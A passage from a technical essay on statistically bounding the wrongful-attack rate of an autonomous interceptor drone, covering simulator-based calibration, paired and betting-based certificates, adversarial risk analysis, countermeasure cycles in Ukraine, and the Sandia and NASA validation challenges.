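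With 999 calibration trials, the error rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of trials that the engineers might have flown. For any single set, there is a 37% chance that the actual error rate is higher. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 for the set they actually flew, engineers need 2,995 trials, according to a formula from Vincent and colleagues.

### Calibrating on simulated engagements

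Nobody will fly 999 trials of every software version, so engineers might calibrate on simulated margins. They could simulate a million engagements and find the value that only 1 in 1,000 margins fall below. If the simulated mean is 4, that value is 0.91. But if the real mean is 3, about 1.8% of real margins fall below 0.91, which is 18 times the intended rate. Simulated and real margins are not exchangeable, because the real ones tend to be lower.

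One repair is to weight each simulated run, as in importance sampling, by how much likelier its conditions are in the real world than in the simulator (the likelihood ratio). Suppose the interceptor's mean margin is 3 in thick dust and 4 otherwise, and thick dust occurs in 1% of simulated engagements but 20% of real ones. Each run in thick dust then gets a weight of 20 and every other run a weight of about 0.81. Weighting raises the estimated failure rate from $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$.

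The same weights work in conformal prediction. Instead of counting the sorted scores, engineers add up their weights until the sum reaches a share $1-\alpha$ of the total. The total includes the weight of the next engagement, so unusual conditions require more trials. If only 1% of the live calibration trials took place in thick dust and the next engagement is also in thick dust, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 20,000 trials instead of 999.

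Weighting by conditions assumes that the simulator produces the right margins for any given conditions and errs only in how often those conditions occur. A simulator that renders dust badly breaks this assumption. To correct for that, engineers would need the likelihood ratio of the margins, which they cannot calculate without knowing how often real margins fall below zero. Weighting also cannot account for conditions that the simulator never samples.

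Fitting the simulator to real data relies on a similar assumption. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits a distribution over a simulator's physical constants to recorded data. They prove that the distribution converges to the true constants as the data grow, but only if some setting of the constants makes the simulator match the real system, which model discrepancy rules out.

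### A limit on the distance between simulation and reality

Engineers can also make no claim about how the simulator is wrong and state only how wrong it may be. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the simulated and real distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, then

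$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \varepsilon,$$

because a failure is one such event. With a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 and a distance of 0.01, the real failure probability could be anything up to 0.0101, about 100 times the simulated rate. That limit cannot be tightened without more information. A weapon that behaves exactly as simulated in 99% of engagements and always fails in the rest is within a distance of 0.01.

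For a normally distributed margin, a distance of 0.01 is small. It corresponds to shifting the whole curve by 0.025 standard deviations, which would raise a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by only about 10%. But engineers cannot tell from the distance whether the error is a harmless shift like this or is concentrated in failures, so the bound has to add the full distance to the simulated failure probability. To get a bound of 2 in 10,000, they would have to show that the distance is no more than 0.0001. Without further assumptions, that would take at least 30,000 live trials, as many as measuring the failure rate directly.

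Vincent and colleagues use a one-sided version of this limit. Their basic method treats a simulator as a random number generator and needs only independent runs, however complicated the robot. It assumes an exact simulator, which they concede never exists, so they add an allowance for the gap between simulation and reality. They compare the cumulative distributions of a cost in the two settings and limit how far the simulated curve may lie above the real one. A shift towards lower costs in reality does not add to the gap. For pass/fail results, the method again adds an allowance to the simulated failure rate.

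Suppose a million simulated engagements of the interceptor contain 100 failures. With 95% confidence, the simulator's failure rate is below about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. Adding an allowance of 0.01 for the difference between simulation and reality raises the bound to 1.01%, and further runs would hardly lower it. If the engineers instead wanted the margin that 99.9% of engagements exceed, the method could not give one, because the 1% allowance is larger than the 0.1% tail.

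Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated four-legged robot, using the same simulator with different noise to represent reality. With allowances of up to 0.15, the bounds kept their stated confidence whenever the actual gap was within the allowance. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be difficult, and their method does not estimate it.

A single allowance also has to be large enough for the conditions in which the simulator is least accurate. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the allowance vary with the robot's state and control input. At each of many sampled states, they run a detailed simulator that includes random effects several times, average the results and record how far the average differs from a simple mathematical model. They then fit a function that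 lies above all the differences, and add margins for sampling error and for the states between the samples. A controller designed to tolerate any disturbance within that function should work in the detailed simulator with a stated probability.

An earlier version of the method ignored randomness. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran its controller 1,000 times from one starting point in a simulator, the small wheeled robot crashed 44 times.

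The new function measures the gap between two simulators, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed one is close to reality. Measuring the gap to the real world the same way would take repeated live trials at every sampled state. Their formula requires 10,000 runs for each state and input to reduce the allowance for sampling error to a tenth of the natural scatter, with a 1% chance of error. The function also limits only the error in the average result, but rare failures depend on unusual results.

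### Paired trials

The size of the gap can also come from data. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim, which recreates every live trial in the simulator and uses the pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. The underlying idea, prediction-powered inference, comes from statistics, where researchers use a few expensive measurements to correct many cheap predictions. The estimate of the average real score is

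$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

where the $f_j$ are the scores from $N$ additional simulated runs, and $y_i$ and $f_i$ are the live and simulated scores of pair $i$. If the simulator is too optimistic by 0.1 on average, the second term is $-0.1$ on average and cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a bad simulator.

With enough simulated runs, the simulator affects the precision of the estimate only through the scatter of the differences $y_i - f_i$. The method is more precise than live trials alone only if these differences vary less than the live scores. If live and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5.

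Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and put them down, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, the correlation between live and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs of live and simulated trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the live trials alone. Matching SureSim's interval without a simulator would have taken over 25% more live trials. With another control program, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved about 20% of live trials. When they restricted the starting positions to three easy ones, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

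*Sim2Val* (2025) also uses paired trials, but weights the simulated correction as a control variate, the technique described earlier for pairs of simulators. It adds a learned function that predicts the real result from the simulated one and features of the scenario, which raises the correlation. With the best weight, any correlation lowers the variance, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes. Badithela and colleagues object that the confidence intervals in such a method depend on a variance estimate that can be too low in small samples. In their test, which used one simulator in place of reality, the intervals contained the true value less often with more simulated runs.

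Pairs of pass/fail results are almost useless for bounding the rate of rare failures. If 60 live engagements and their simulated copies all pass, every difference is zero, and the corrected estimate equals the simulated failure rate. But at 95% confidence, 60 agreeing pairs are still consistent with a kind of failure that occurs in up to 4.9% of real engagements and never in the simulator. The upper bound on the real failure rate is therefore about 5%, however many engagements the engineers simulate.

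Pairs of margins are much more useful. If the interceptor's live and simulated margins have a correlation of 0.9, ten pairs estimate the mean margin as precisely as 53 live trials without a simulator. For an estimated mean of 3.5, the confidence interval narrows from 2.88–4.12 to 3.23–3.77. The failure probability is then between $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6 \times 10^{-4}$, an eightfold range instead of a hundredfold one. This calculation again assumes a normal curve, because only that assumption lets us calculate the failure probability from the mean.

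### Betting against possible failure rates

SureSim needs a simulated copy of every live trial, which may be hard to make. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids this requirement by using simulators only to decide how to bet on the live results.

Imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 against every possible value $\mu$ of the weapon's average score. Before live trial $t$, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, and after the trial's score $y_t$ is known, the wealth becomes

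$$M_t(\mu) = M_{t-1}(\mu)\,\bigl[1+\lambda_t(\mu)\,(y_t-\mu)\bigr].$$

If $\mu$ is the true average, $y_t - \mu$ is zero on average, so the game is fair. Jean Ville proved that \$1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to \$20 in a fair game. The engineers therefore rule out any value against which the wealth reaches \$20. The remaining values form the certificate, an interval that contains the true average with 95% confidence. This confidence holds at all times at once, so engineers can check the interval after each trial and stop when they like.

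The stakes come from a bank of simulators, each of which supplies a predicted mean and variance for the score. After every live trial, the algorithm gives more weight to the simulators that made the result look likely. It averages their predictions into a mean $m_t$ and a variance $v_t$, and stakes

$$\lambda_t(\mu) = \frac{\kappa\,(m_t-\mu)}{v_t+(m_t-\mu)^2},$$

where $\kappa$, at most 1, sets how boldly it bets. A cap on the stake keeps the wealth above zero.

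For example, suppose the score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the simulators predict a success rate of 0.9. Against a candidate rate of 0.5, the stake is 1.6 when $\kappa = 1$. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Six successes in a row turn \$1 into \$34, which rules out 0.5. If the simulators had wrongly predicted a success rate of 0.1, each success would have cut the wealth to a fifth of its value, and the interval would have stayed wide.

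Bad simulators therefore reduce precision but cannot make the certificate invalid. The proof requires only that the gambler fix each stake before seeing the result, and that only live results change the wealth. Chen and Weng also show that the bank should contain at least one simulator with nearly the right mean and variance. Adding poor ones does little harm, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their number.

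They tested the method on artificial data and on three kinds of robot: a humanoid following movement commands, a four-legged robot recovering from a push, and a wheeled arm locating a target. On average, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. The certificates were 32.3% narrower with 30 or fewer live samples, and 10% narrower with ten or fewer. The average excludes SureSim, which they could apply to only one of the robot tasks, and the ordinary t-test, whose intervals were sometimes narrower but do not have guaranteed coverage.

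Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for two of the robots. They replayed old test results and used artificial distributions as the simulator bank. Much of the gain there must come from better betting, since those distributions contained no information about the robots' physics. For the humanoid, a bank of three real simulators performed about as well as artificial banks that were much larger.

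### Guarantees for software that keeps changing

Each new software version needs a new certificate, and the chances of error add up. If engineers allow each certificate a 5% chance of being wrong, the total allowance reaches 100% after 20 versions. Choosing among versions causes a similar problem. Vincent and colleagues show that if engineers calculate a 95% bound for each of 20 versions and pick the version with the lowest bound, confidence in that bound can fall to 36%. Restoring 95% confidence that the interceptor's failure probability is below $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ would require each version to pass about 4,400 live trials instead of 2,200.

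Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present Dejavu, a method that limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe version of a system. It starts with a deployed version known to be safe. Engineers train a replacement in a simulator, then evaluate it on real recordings of the old version. A recorded run counts for more if the replacement would have been more likely than the old version to take the same actions. A betting method like Chen and Weng's gives an upper bound on the replacement's average cost, and engineers deploy the replacement only if the bound is below a set limit.

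Dejavu limits its total chance of error by dividing a fixed allowance among successive tests in shrinking shares. The shares start at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of the allowance, and the infinite series sums to 1. When a replacement passes, its share carries over to the next test. A poor simulator produces replacements that need more real data to pass, or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

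Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. They trained replacements in a deliberately optimistic simulator and used a second simulated environment to represent the real world. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its allowance for unsafe deployments and collected more reward than the other methods that stayed safe.

Applying Dejavu to a weapon would be difficult. The old version must have some chance of taking every action that its replacement might take, so it would sometimes have to attack, at random, objects that it would normally leave alone. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same, an assumption that an adapting opponent would violate. And because it bounds an average, it needs a lot of data when failures are rare. If each wrongful attack counts as 1 and the limit on the average is $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, the formula of Tangri and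 Calliess, with the error allowance from their experiments, requires on average at least 5,900 real engagements to approve the first replacement, even if it never fails.

### What a bound on rare failures has to assume

SureSim, betting certificates and Dejavu all bound an average score. In principle they also apply to a failure probability, which is the average of a score that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In practice, any method that holds for every possible simulator and assumes nothing about the shape of the tail needs as many live trials as testing without a simulator.

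To see why, suppose a weapon fails once in 740 engagements but its simulator wrongly shows almost no failures. The weapon has a 6.7% chance of passing 2,000 live trials without a failure. A method that reported an upper bound below 1 in 740 after such a run would be wrong more than 5% of the time, so it could not claim 95% confidence. It would need about 2,200 trials without a failure. In Chen and Weng's method, a gambler who stakes everything on there being no failure also needs about 2,200 trials to reach \$20 against that candidate rate.

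A bound can be lower only if the engineers assume something about how the simulator represents failures. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and ten live trials have passed:

| Method | What engineers assume about the simulator | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Live trials alone | no simulator | 26% |
| Paired trials (Badithela and colleagues) | nothing | 26% at best |
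| Betting (Chen and Weng) | nothing | 26% at best |
| Distance limit of 0.01 (Vincent and colleagues) | real failure rate at most 0.01 higher | 1.01% |
| Ratio limit of 10 | no outcome more than 10 times as common in reality | 0.1% |
| Likelihood-ratio weighting | right margins under all conditions, known frequency of conditions | 0.01%, adjusted for the conditions |

The ratio limit in the table is related to the distance limit but stricter. It multiplies the simulated rate instead of adding to it, so the bound stays small when the simulated rate is small. But it assumes that the simulator reproduces every cause of failure at a tenth or more of its real frequency, and leaving out a single cause, such as one bad sun angle, violates that assumption.

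## What happens to the bound when an adversary adapts?

An opponent can add a cause of failure that did not exist when engineers built the simulator, by studying how the interceptor behaves in service and changing equipment or tactics in response. A countermeasure meant only to get more drones past the interceptor can also make wrongful attacks more common. Lebanon24's *بحليب مزّيف وأجهزة أخرى*, an Arabic summary of a Reuters report, quotes Ukrainian drone commanders who say that Russian forces now hide military supplies in civilian vehicles. Retraining a weapon's classifier to recognise disguised targets will probably shrink its margin for real civilian vehicles.

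Uncertainty about countermeasures is neither aleatory nor epistemic in the usual sense. Light and clutter vary by chance, with frequencies that don't depend on whether anyone fields the weapon, but the frequency of a countermeasure does. The dust constant has a definite value that a laboratory can measure before the weapon enters service, but no experiment can measure the opponent's response to the interceptor because that response does not exist yet.

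Part of the problem is still ordinary ignorance, since spies might discover what equipment the opponent already owns. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the uncertainty about an opponent into three parts. Uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have made their choices is aleatory, while uncertainty about the opponent's aims, resources and beliefs is epistemic. The third part, concept uncertainty, is ignorance of how the opponent decides, for example by careful calculation or by habit.

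An opponent can also exploit chance variation by choosing when to attack. An article published by CEPA, a policy institute, describes how Russian forces in late 2025 waited for thick fog before sending armoured vehicles forward, because most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. In the earlier example with thick dust in 20% of engagements, the interceptor's failure probability was $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$. If the opponent flies only in thick dust, the mean margin is always 3 and the failure probability rises to $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, more than four times as high, even with the same interceptor and the same weather patterns.

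### Putting odds on countermeasures

The simplest treatment is to add countermeasures to the simulator as one more random input. Engineers list the possible countermeasures, give each one a probability $\pi_c$, and calculate

$$p = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the failure probability when the opponent uses countermeasure $c$. One entry in the list is "no countermeasure".

With an allowance of 0.5 for model discrepancy, the interceptor's mean margin is between 2.5 and 4.5, and its failure probability is between $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$. Suppose one countermeasure can lower the mean margin by 0.5. In engagements where the adversary uses it, the upper bound on the failure probability rises to $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$. If the engineers expect to meet it in a tenth of engagements and average over all of them, the upper bound rises only to $7.9 \times 10^{-3}$.

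The engineers could estimate that share from past engagements. One formula given by Banks and colleagues adds a small starting count to the number of times the opponent has taken each action, then divides each sum by the total to get that action's probability. If the opponent has not used the countermeasure in 100 engagements, and "used" and "not used" each start with a count of one, the probability of use is 1/102. The top of the range then changes only slightly, to $6.4 \times 10^{-3}$. But the opponent may have ignored the countermeasure only because the interceptor was not yet worth countering.

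### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the United States set up the Department of Homeland Security, risk analysts argued over a standard formula that multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They saw "no fundamental difference" between judging such probabilities for terrorists and judging them for natural or engineered systems.

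Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two and thinks the bottom two are too difficult will choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and pick the attack they consider most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

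Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker can afford one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. Under the standard analysis, the defender expects attack B and protects only against it, which is expected to save 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both.

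Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker then switches to A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting against both now saves 576,000. The correct probability of attack A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can find out. A defender who does not know the attacker's research options cannot tell which value is correct.

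Past data can mislead too. In another of their examples, 46% of earlier A attacks succeeded but only 11% of B attacks, so A looks like the weakness to fix. The defender doesn't know that well-trained attackers had nearly always chosen A. Those attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while less-trained attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Better defences against A would push both groups towards B and roughly double their success rates. An older interceptor's performance records could mislead engineers in the same way if the opponent's best crews favoured one tactic.

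Ezell and Collins replied in *Letter to the Editor* (2011). As quoted by Brown and Cox, the letter makes three main objections: intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, toy examples do not show that the alternative would work at full scale, and a military system for predicting crises had to meet a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, respond that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They also cite an evaluation of the crisis-prediction system, which found that a naive model could come close to the standard by assuming that nothing would change, even though such a model misses every new conflict.

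For weapons, a forecast that the opponent will do next month what it did last month will usually be right, but it will miss every new countermeasure. Ezell and Collins are right, though, that toy examples don't show how to analyse a real system. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but object to analyses that leave this out. Intelligence about an opponent still helps analysts decide which countermeasures are possible, even when it can't support a probability for each.

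### The worst case over a stated set

Brown and Cox recommend what mathematicians call robust optimisation. The defender gives no probabilities to the attacker's options, but lists everything that is consistent with what the defender knows and prepares for the worst of it. For a weapon, the engineers state a set $C$ of countermeasures, including none at all, and calculate

$$\overline p = \max_{c \in C}\ \max_{\theta}\ p(\theta, c),$$

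where $\theta$ stands for the fixed unknowns, such as the dust constant. The upper bound is therefore a maximum over the opponent's choices as well as over the engineers' ignorance. In a nested Monte Carlo calculation, the countermeasure joins the outer loop.

If the set contains the countermeasure that lowers the interceptor's mean margin by 0.5, the upper bound rises from $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$, or one wrongful attack in 44 engagements. The lower bound stays at $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ because the opponent may never use the countermeasure. If the engineers were sure the opponent would always use it, the mean margin would lie between 2 and 4, and the lower bound would rise to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

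The upper bound depends heavily on where the engineers draw the boundary of the set:

| Largest drop in the mean margin that the set allows | Upper bound | Upper bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62% | 1,800 |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 6,700 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 47,000 |

The simulator can estimate how much a given countermeasure lowers the margin, but not which countermeasures belong in the set. Choosing them depends on judgements about the opponent's money, skill and time. Even when two countermeasures each lower the mean by 0.5, the upper bound depends on how they combine. It is 6.7% if the opponent can use both at once and their effects add up, but it may still be 2.3% if they interfere with each other. With no limit on what the opponent can do, the upper bound is close to 100% and therefore uninformative.

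It therefore matters who decides which countermeasures belong in the set. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to call a countermeasure impracticable, while a test office that would be blamed for a disaster has a reason to include it. A red team, a group that plays the opponent and tries to defeat the weapon, can settle some of these arguments. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon invest in red-teaming and testing environments and warns against deep cuts to its testing capacity. A red team can show that a countermeasure works, which puts it in the set, but its failure to find others does not show that none exist.

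Ukraine's first requirement for interceptor drones shows how a reasonable boundary can turn out to be too narrow. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, a state technology agency launched a competition in April 2024 for drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h. By the summer of 2026, Russia was launching large numbers of jet-powered drones at 240 to 500 km/h. Another example is the drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Wiggins (2026) describes it as an important response to heavy jamming. Engineers who listed only better radios as countermeasures would have left it out.

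### Modelling the opponent's choice

The worst case assumes that the opponent will do whatever causes the most wrongful attacks. Opponents usually want their own drones to get through, and may not care about wrongful attacks or may even benefit from them. Analysts use game theory to estimate what opponents would choose. The defender chooses a weapon, expecting the opponent to see it and respond in the way that best serves its own goals.

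This calculation requires the defender to know the opponent's aims and beliefs. Banks and colleagues consider that unrealistic in security problems, where opponents hide them. They also object that game theory assumes a hyperlogical opponent, that some games have several solutions with no clear way to choose among them, and that its answers tend to be pessimistic and expensive.

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combine game theory with statistical risk analysis. The defender still works through the opponent's decision, but treats the opponent's aims and beliefs as uncertain. For a weapon that the opponent can observe, the calculation has four steps:

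1. Fix the defender's own decision $d$, such as how many interceptors to field.
2. Draw a possible opponent at random, with particular aims and beliefs, from a distribution that expresses what the defender thinks likely.
3. Work out which countermeasure would serve that opponent best.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which countermeasure $c$ comes out best is its probability, $\pi(c \mid d)$.

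The failure probability is still an average over countermeasures, but the probability of each countermeasure now depends on the defender's decision. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* says that people often ignore this dependence, even at the highest levels of national security.

Suppose that developing a countermeasure to the interceptor costs the opponent between 0 and 1 in some unit. The countermeasure is worth between 0 and 2 to the opponent if the defender fields a large fleet, and between 0 and 0.5 if the fleet is small. If all values in each interval are equally likely, the countermeasure is worth more than it costs in 75% of draws for the large fleet and 25% for the small one. At the unfavourable end of the range, the average failure probability per engagement is therefore higher for the large fleet ($1.9 \times 10^{-2}$) than for the small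 one ($1.0 \times 10^{-2}$), although the drones are identical.

If the opponent adopts the countermeasure, it will probably do so everywhere, so the average again obscures an uncertainty that all engagements share. The average failure probability for the large fleet is $1.9 \times 10^{-2}$, but its commander faces either $2.3 \times 10^{-2}$ or $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$, depending on whether the opponent adopts the countermeasure.

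*Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as an answer to the shortcomings of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. This method addresses Brown and Cox's complaint that fixed odds ignore the attacker's reaction, but not their point about missing knowledge, because a countermeasure that nobody on the defender's side has imagined gets a probability of zero. The odds also depend on the assumed costs and benefits. Banks and colleagues admit that the probability of the opponent's actions is the hardest quantity to obtain, and that every way of estimating it takes significant effort.

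One suggested way to handle concept uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the opponent reasons, is to use a mixture. An analyst might give equal weight to an opponent who seeks a game-theoretic solution, one who does not think strategically, and one who responds to a defender assumed to be non-strategic. An interceptor of the second type would keep flying as before, while one of the third type would adapt to the current weapon without expecting the engineers to update it. The mixture makes the assumptions explicit, but its weights may have no more evidence behind them than a flat distribution on the mean margin.

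### How quickly a bound goes out of date

Whichever treatment engineers choose, they base it on the countermeasures that seem possible at the time. Reports from Ukraine suggest that such a judgement may last only weeks or months. According to CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026), a French parliamentary committee documented that one side takes six weeks on average to counter the other's new technology. In a CEPA article, the drone specialist Samuel Bendett put the cycle at two weeks to three months, and the war correspondent David Kirichenko said it typically takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks.

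These figures are rough, because it is unclear what counts as a new technology or a successful counter to it. The contest over jet-powered drones took longer. Ukraine had learned to shoot down about 90% of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones, according to Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered ones from about 450 in June 2026 to about 2,850 in August. In early October, *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that nearly half were getting through. By December, Ukraine's General Staff claimed to be intercepting 77.4% of them, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026).

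The share of drones getting through rose from about 10% to almost 50% when Russia switched to jets, and had fallen to about 23% a few months later. An estimate from the period of propeller-driven drones would at first have been too low by a factor of nearly five. These are one side's wartime figures for all its air defences, and they measure missed targets rather than attacks on the wrong objects, which could change differently.

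The electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington says in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that "any advantage you get is temporary." Suppose, for example, that the opponent introduces a new countermeasure every six weeks, and each lowers the interceptor's mean margin by 0.2. If the engineers do nothing, the failure probability at the unfavourable end of the range rises from 0.62% to 1.1%, 1.8% and then 2.9%. The 2.3% bound allowed for a total drop of 0.5, so it fails with the third countermeasure, after 18 weeks.

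The engineers would respond by modifying the interceptor. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, says in RUSI's *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026) that armies won't see great results from small batches of drones that they can't modify rapidly. But modifying the interceptor makes its old bound out of date, because a retrained classifier may fail in new ways. The engineers then need new evidence before the next countermeasure arrives. Confirming an upper bound of 2.3% with live trials alone takes about 130 engagements without a failure, or about three a day for six weeks. Confirming $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, the top of the interceptor's original range, takes about 2,200, or about 53 a day over the same period.

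## How wide are the bounds in practice, and what widens them?

The interceptor's numbers are invented, so we can't use them to see how wide the ranges get when engineers start from realistic data. Better evidence comes from challenges, such as those run by Sandia and NASA, in which several teams get the same simulator and data and each estimates a failure probability.

### Sandia's storage tanks

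Sandia's 2014 challenge concerned an imaginary company that stores "Mystery Liquid" under pressure in 450 tanks. No tank had ever failed, but one tank's measurements exceeded a safety specification during routine testing. The teams had to predict the failure probability at maximum load. According to *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016), the probability that the highest stress in the tank wall exceeds the yield stress, at which the metal starts to deform permanently, must be below 1 in 1,000.

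The data came from only six tanks, 1.3% of the fleet. The yield stress was available at only ten places, all on the suspect tank. Nobody had measured the stress in the walls, only how far they moved under load. The simulator left out the tanks' rounded ends and assumed walls of even thickness.

Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, lists the answers of six groups by letter ("V&V" stands for verification and validation):

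| Group | Failure probability | Below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0075 and 0.0068, with high uncertainty | no |
| C | between 0 and 0.0034 | not shown |
| D | $5 \times 10^{-16}$, with 99% confidence | yes |
| E | 0, with low credibility for the simulation | yes |
| F | no prediction, because the data were too poor | no answer |

The highest answer is 15 trillion times group D's. Hu's poster, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, adds that participants split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision. Hu calls all six responses valid and sees no "right" answer. That seems too generous for the numerical estimates, since groups A and D can't both be close to the truth.

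*Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) found significant differences between the teams' methods in every part of the work. Judging by the titles of the published papers, two teams calibrated the simulator with Bayesian methods, one scored the credibility of the prediction, one analysed the economics of validation, and another combined model error with uncertainty about the parameters and the experiments. Choudhary and colleagues used probability boxes, and group C's range is the one they published.

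In an earlier Sandia challenge about heat, the teams' probabilities varied by a factor of about ten, but every approach predicted that the regulatory requirement would not be met, according to Hills, Dowding and Swiler in *Thermal challenge problem*. A spread between teams doesn't change the conclusion about compliance if all the answers lie on the same side of the limit.

### Why the probability-box team called the tanks unsafe

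Choudhary and colleagues, including Roy and Oberkampf, used a version of Roy and Oberkampf's framework. They did not adjust the simulator to the data because they considered the data too scarce. They ran a nested calculation with 50 settings of the unknowns and 200 runs for each, then added two allowances.

The team first allowed for model discrepancy. They used a surrogate model to convert measured wall movements into stresses, pooled the ten results, and compared them with the simulation using a version of the area validation metric that treats overestimates and underestimates separately. After applying a safety factor of 2.7 because the sample was small, they found that the real stress could be up to 4,067 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than simulated, or up to 1,878 psi lower. For comparison, the average yield stress was about 44,200 to 45,000 psi.

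The second allowance was for numerical error. The simulator divides the tank wall into a mesh, and the calculated stress fell every time the mesh became finer. The team's mesh could therefore overestimate the stress by as much as 24%, but not underestimate it. The finest mesh would have cut the allowance to 11%, but each run would have needed about 100 times as much computation.

The resulting failure probability was between 0 and 0.0034, and Choudhary and colleagues concluded that the tanks were not safe. But that range includes values that meet the requirement, so strictly it shows only that nobody had demonstrated the tanks' safety.

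Numerical error widened the box most, but only towards lower stress, so it did not raise the upper bound. The allowance for model discrepancy did raise it. Choudhary and colleagues published the curves they had fitted to the edges of the box, and if the unfavourable curve is moved back by 4,067 psi, the upper bound falls to about 0.0003, which meets the requirement. The verdict therefore depended on ten stress values that nobody had measured directly, multiplied by a safety factor.

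It also rested on an assumption about dependence. The team read the upper bound off the point where the curve for stress crosses the curve for yield stress. Mathematically, this amounts to assuming that the most heavily stressed tanks are always the weakest. The same two curves give quite different results under other assumptions:

| Assumed relation between stress and yield stress | Highest failure probability |
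|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00018 |
| Highest stress always meets lowest yield stress | 0.0034 |
| Nothing assumed | 0.0063 |

If stress and strength were independent, the tanks would pass by a factor of five, but 0.0034 is too low to be an upper bound if nothing is known about how they are related. Corrosion might thin a wall and weaken the metal at the same time, so independence isn't obviously right, but a perfect match between high stress and low strength is also unlikely.

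All of these figures depend on the fitted curves, because 200 runs per setting are too few to show events rarer than 1 in 1,000. The fleet's record of no failures does not show which figure is right either, because the tanks may never have carried the maximum load. If all 450 tanks had stood at full load, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 3% with a failure probability of 0.0075, and 22% with 0.0034.

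### NASA's aircraft and controller

NASA's Langley Research Center invited more than 100 experts to its first uncertainty quantification (UQ) challenge in 2013, and eleven groups accepted. *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) describes the system as a scaled-down test aircraft with a flight controller, subject to 21 uncertain parameters. Some parameters were random with a known distribution, some were constants known only to within an interval, and some were random with an uncertain distribution.

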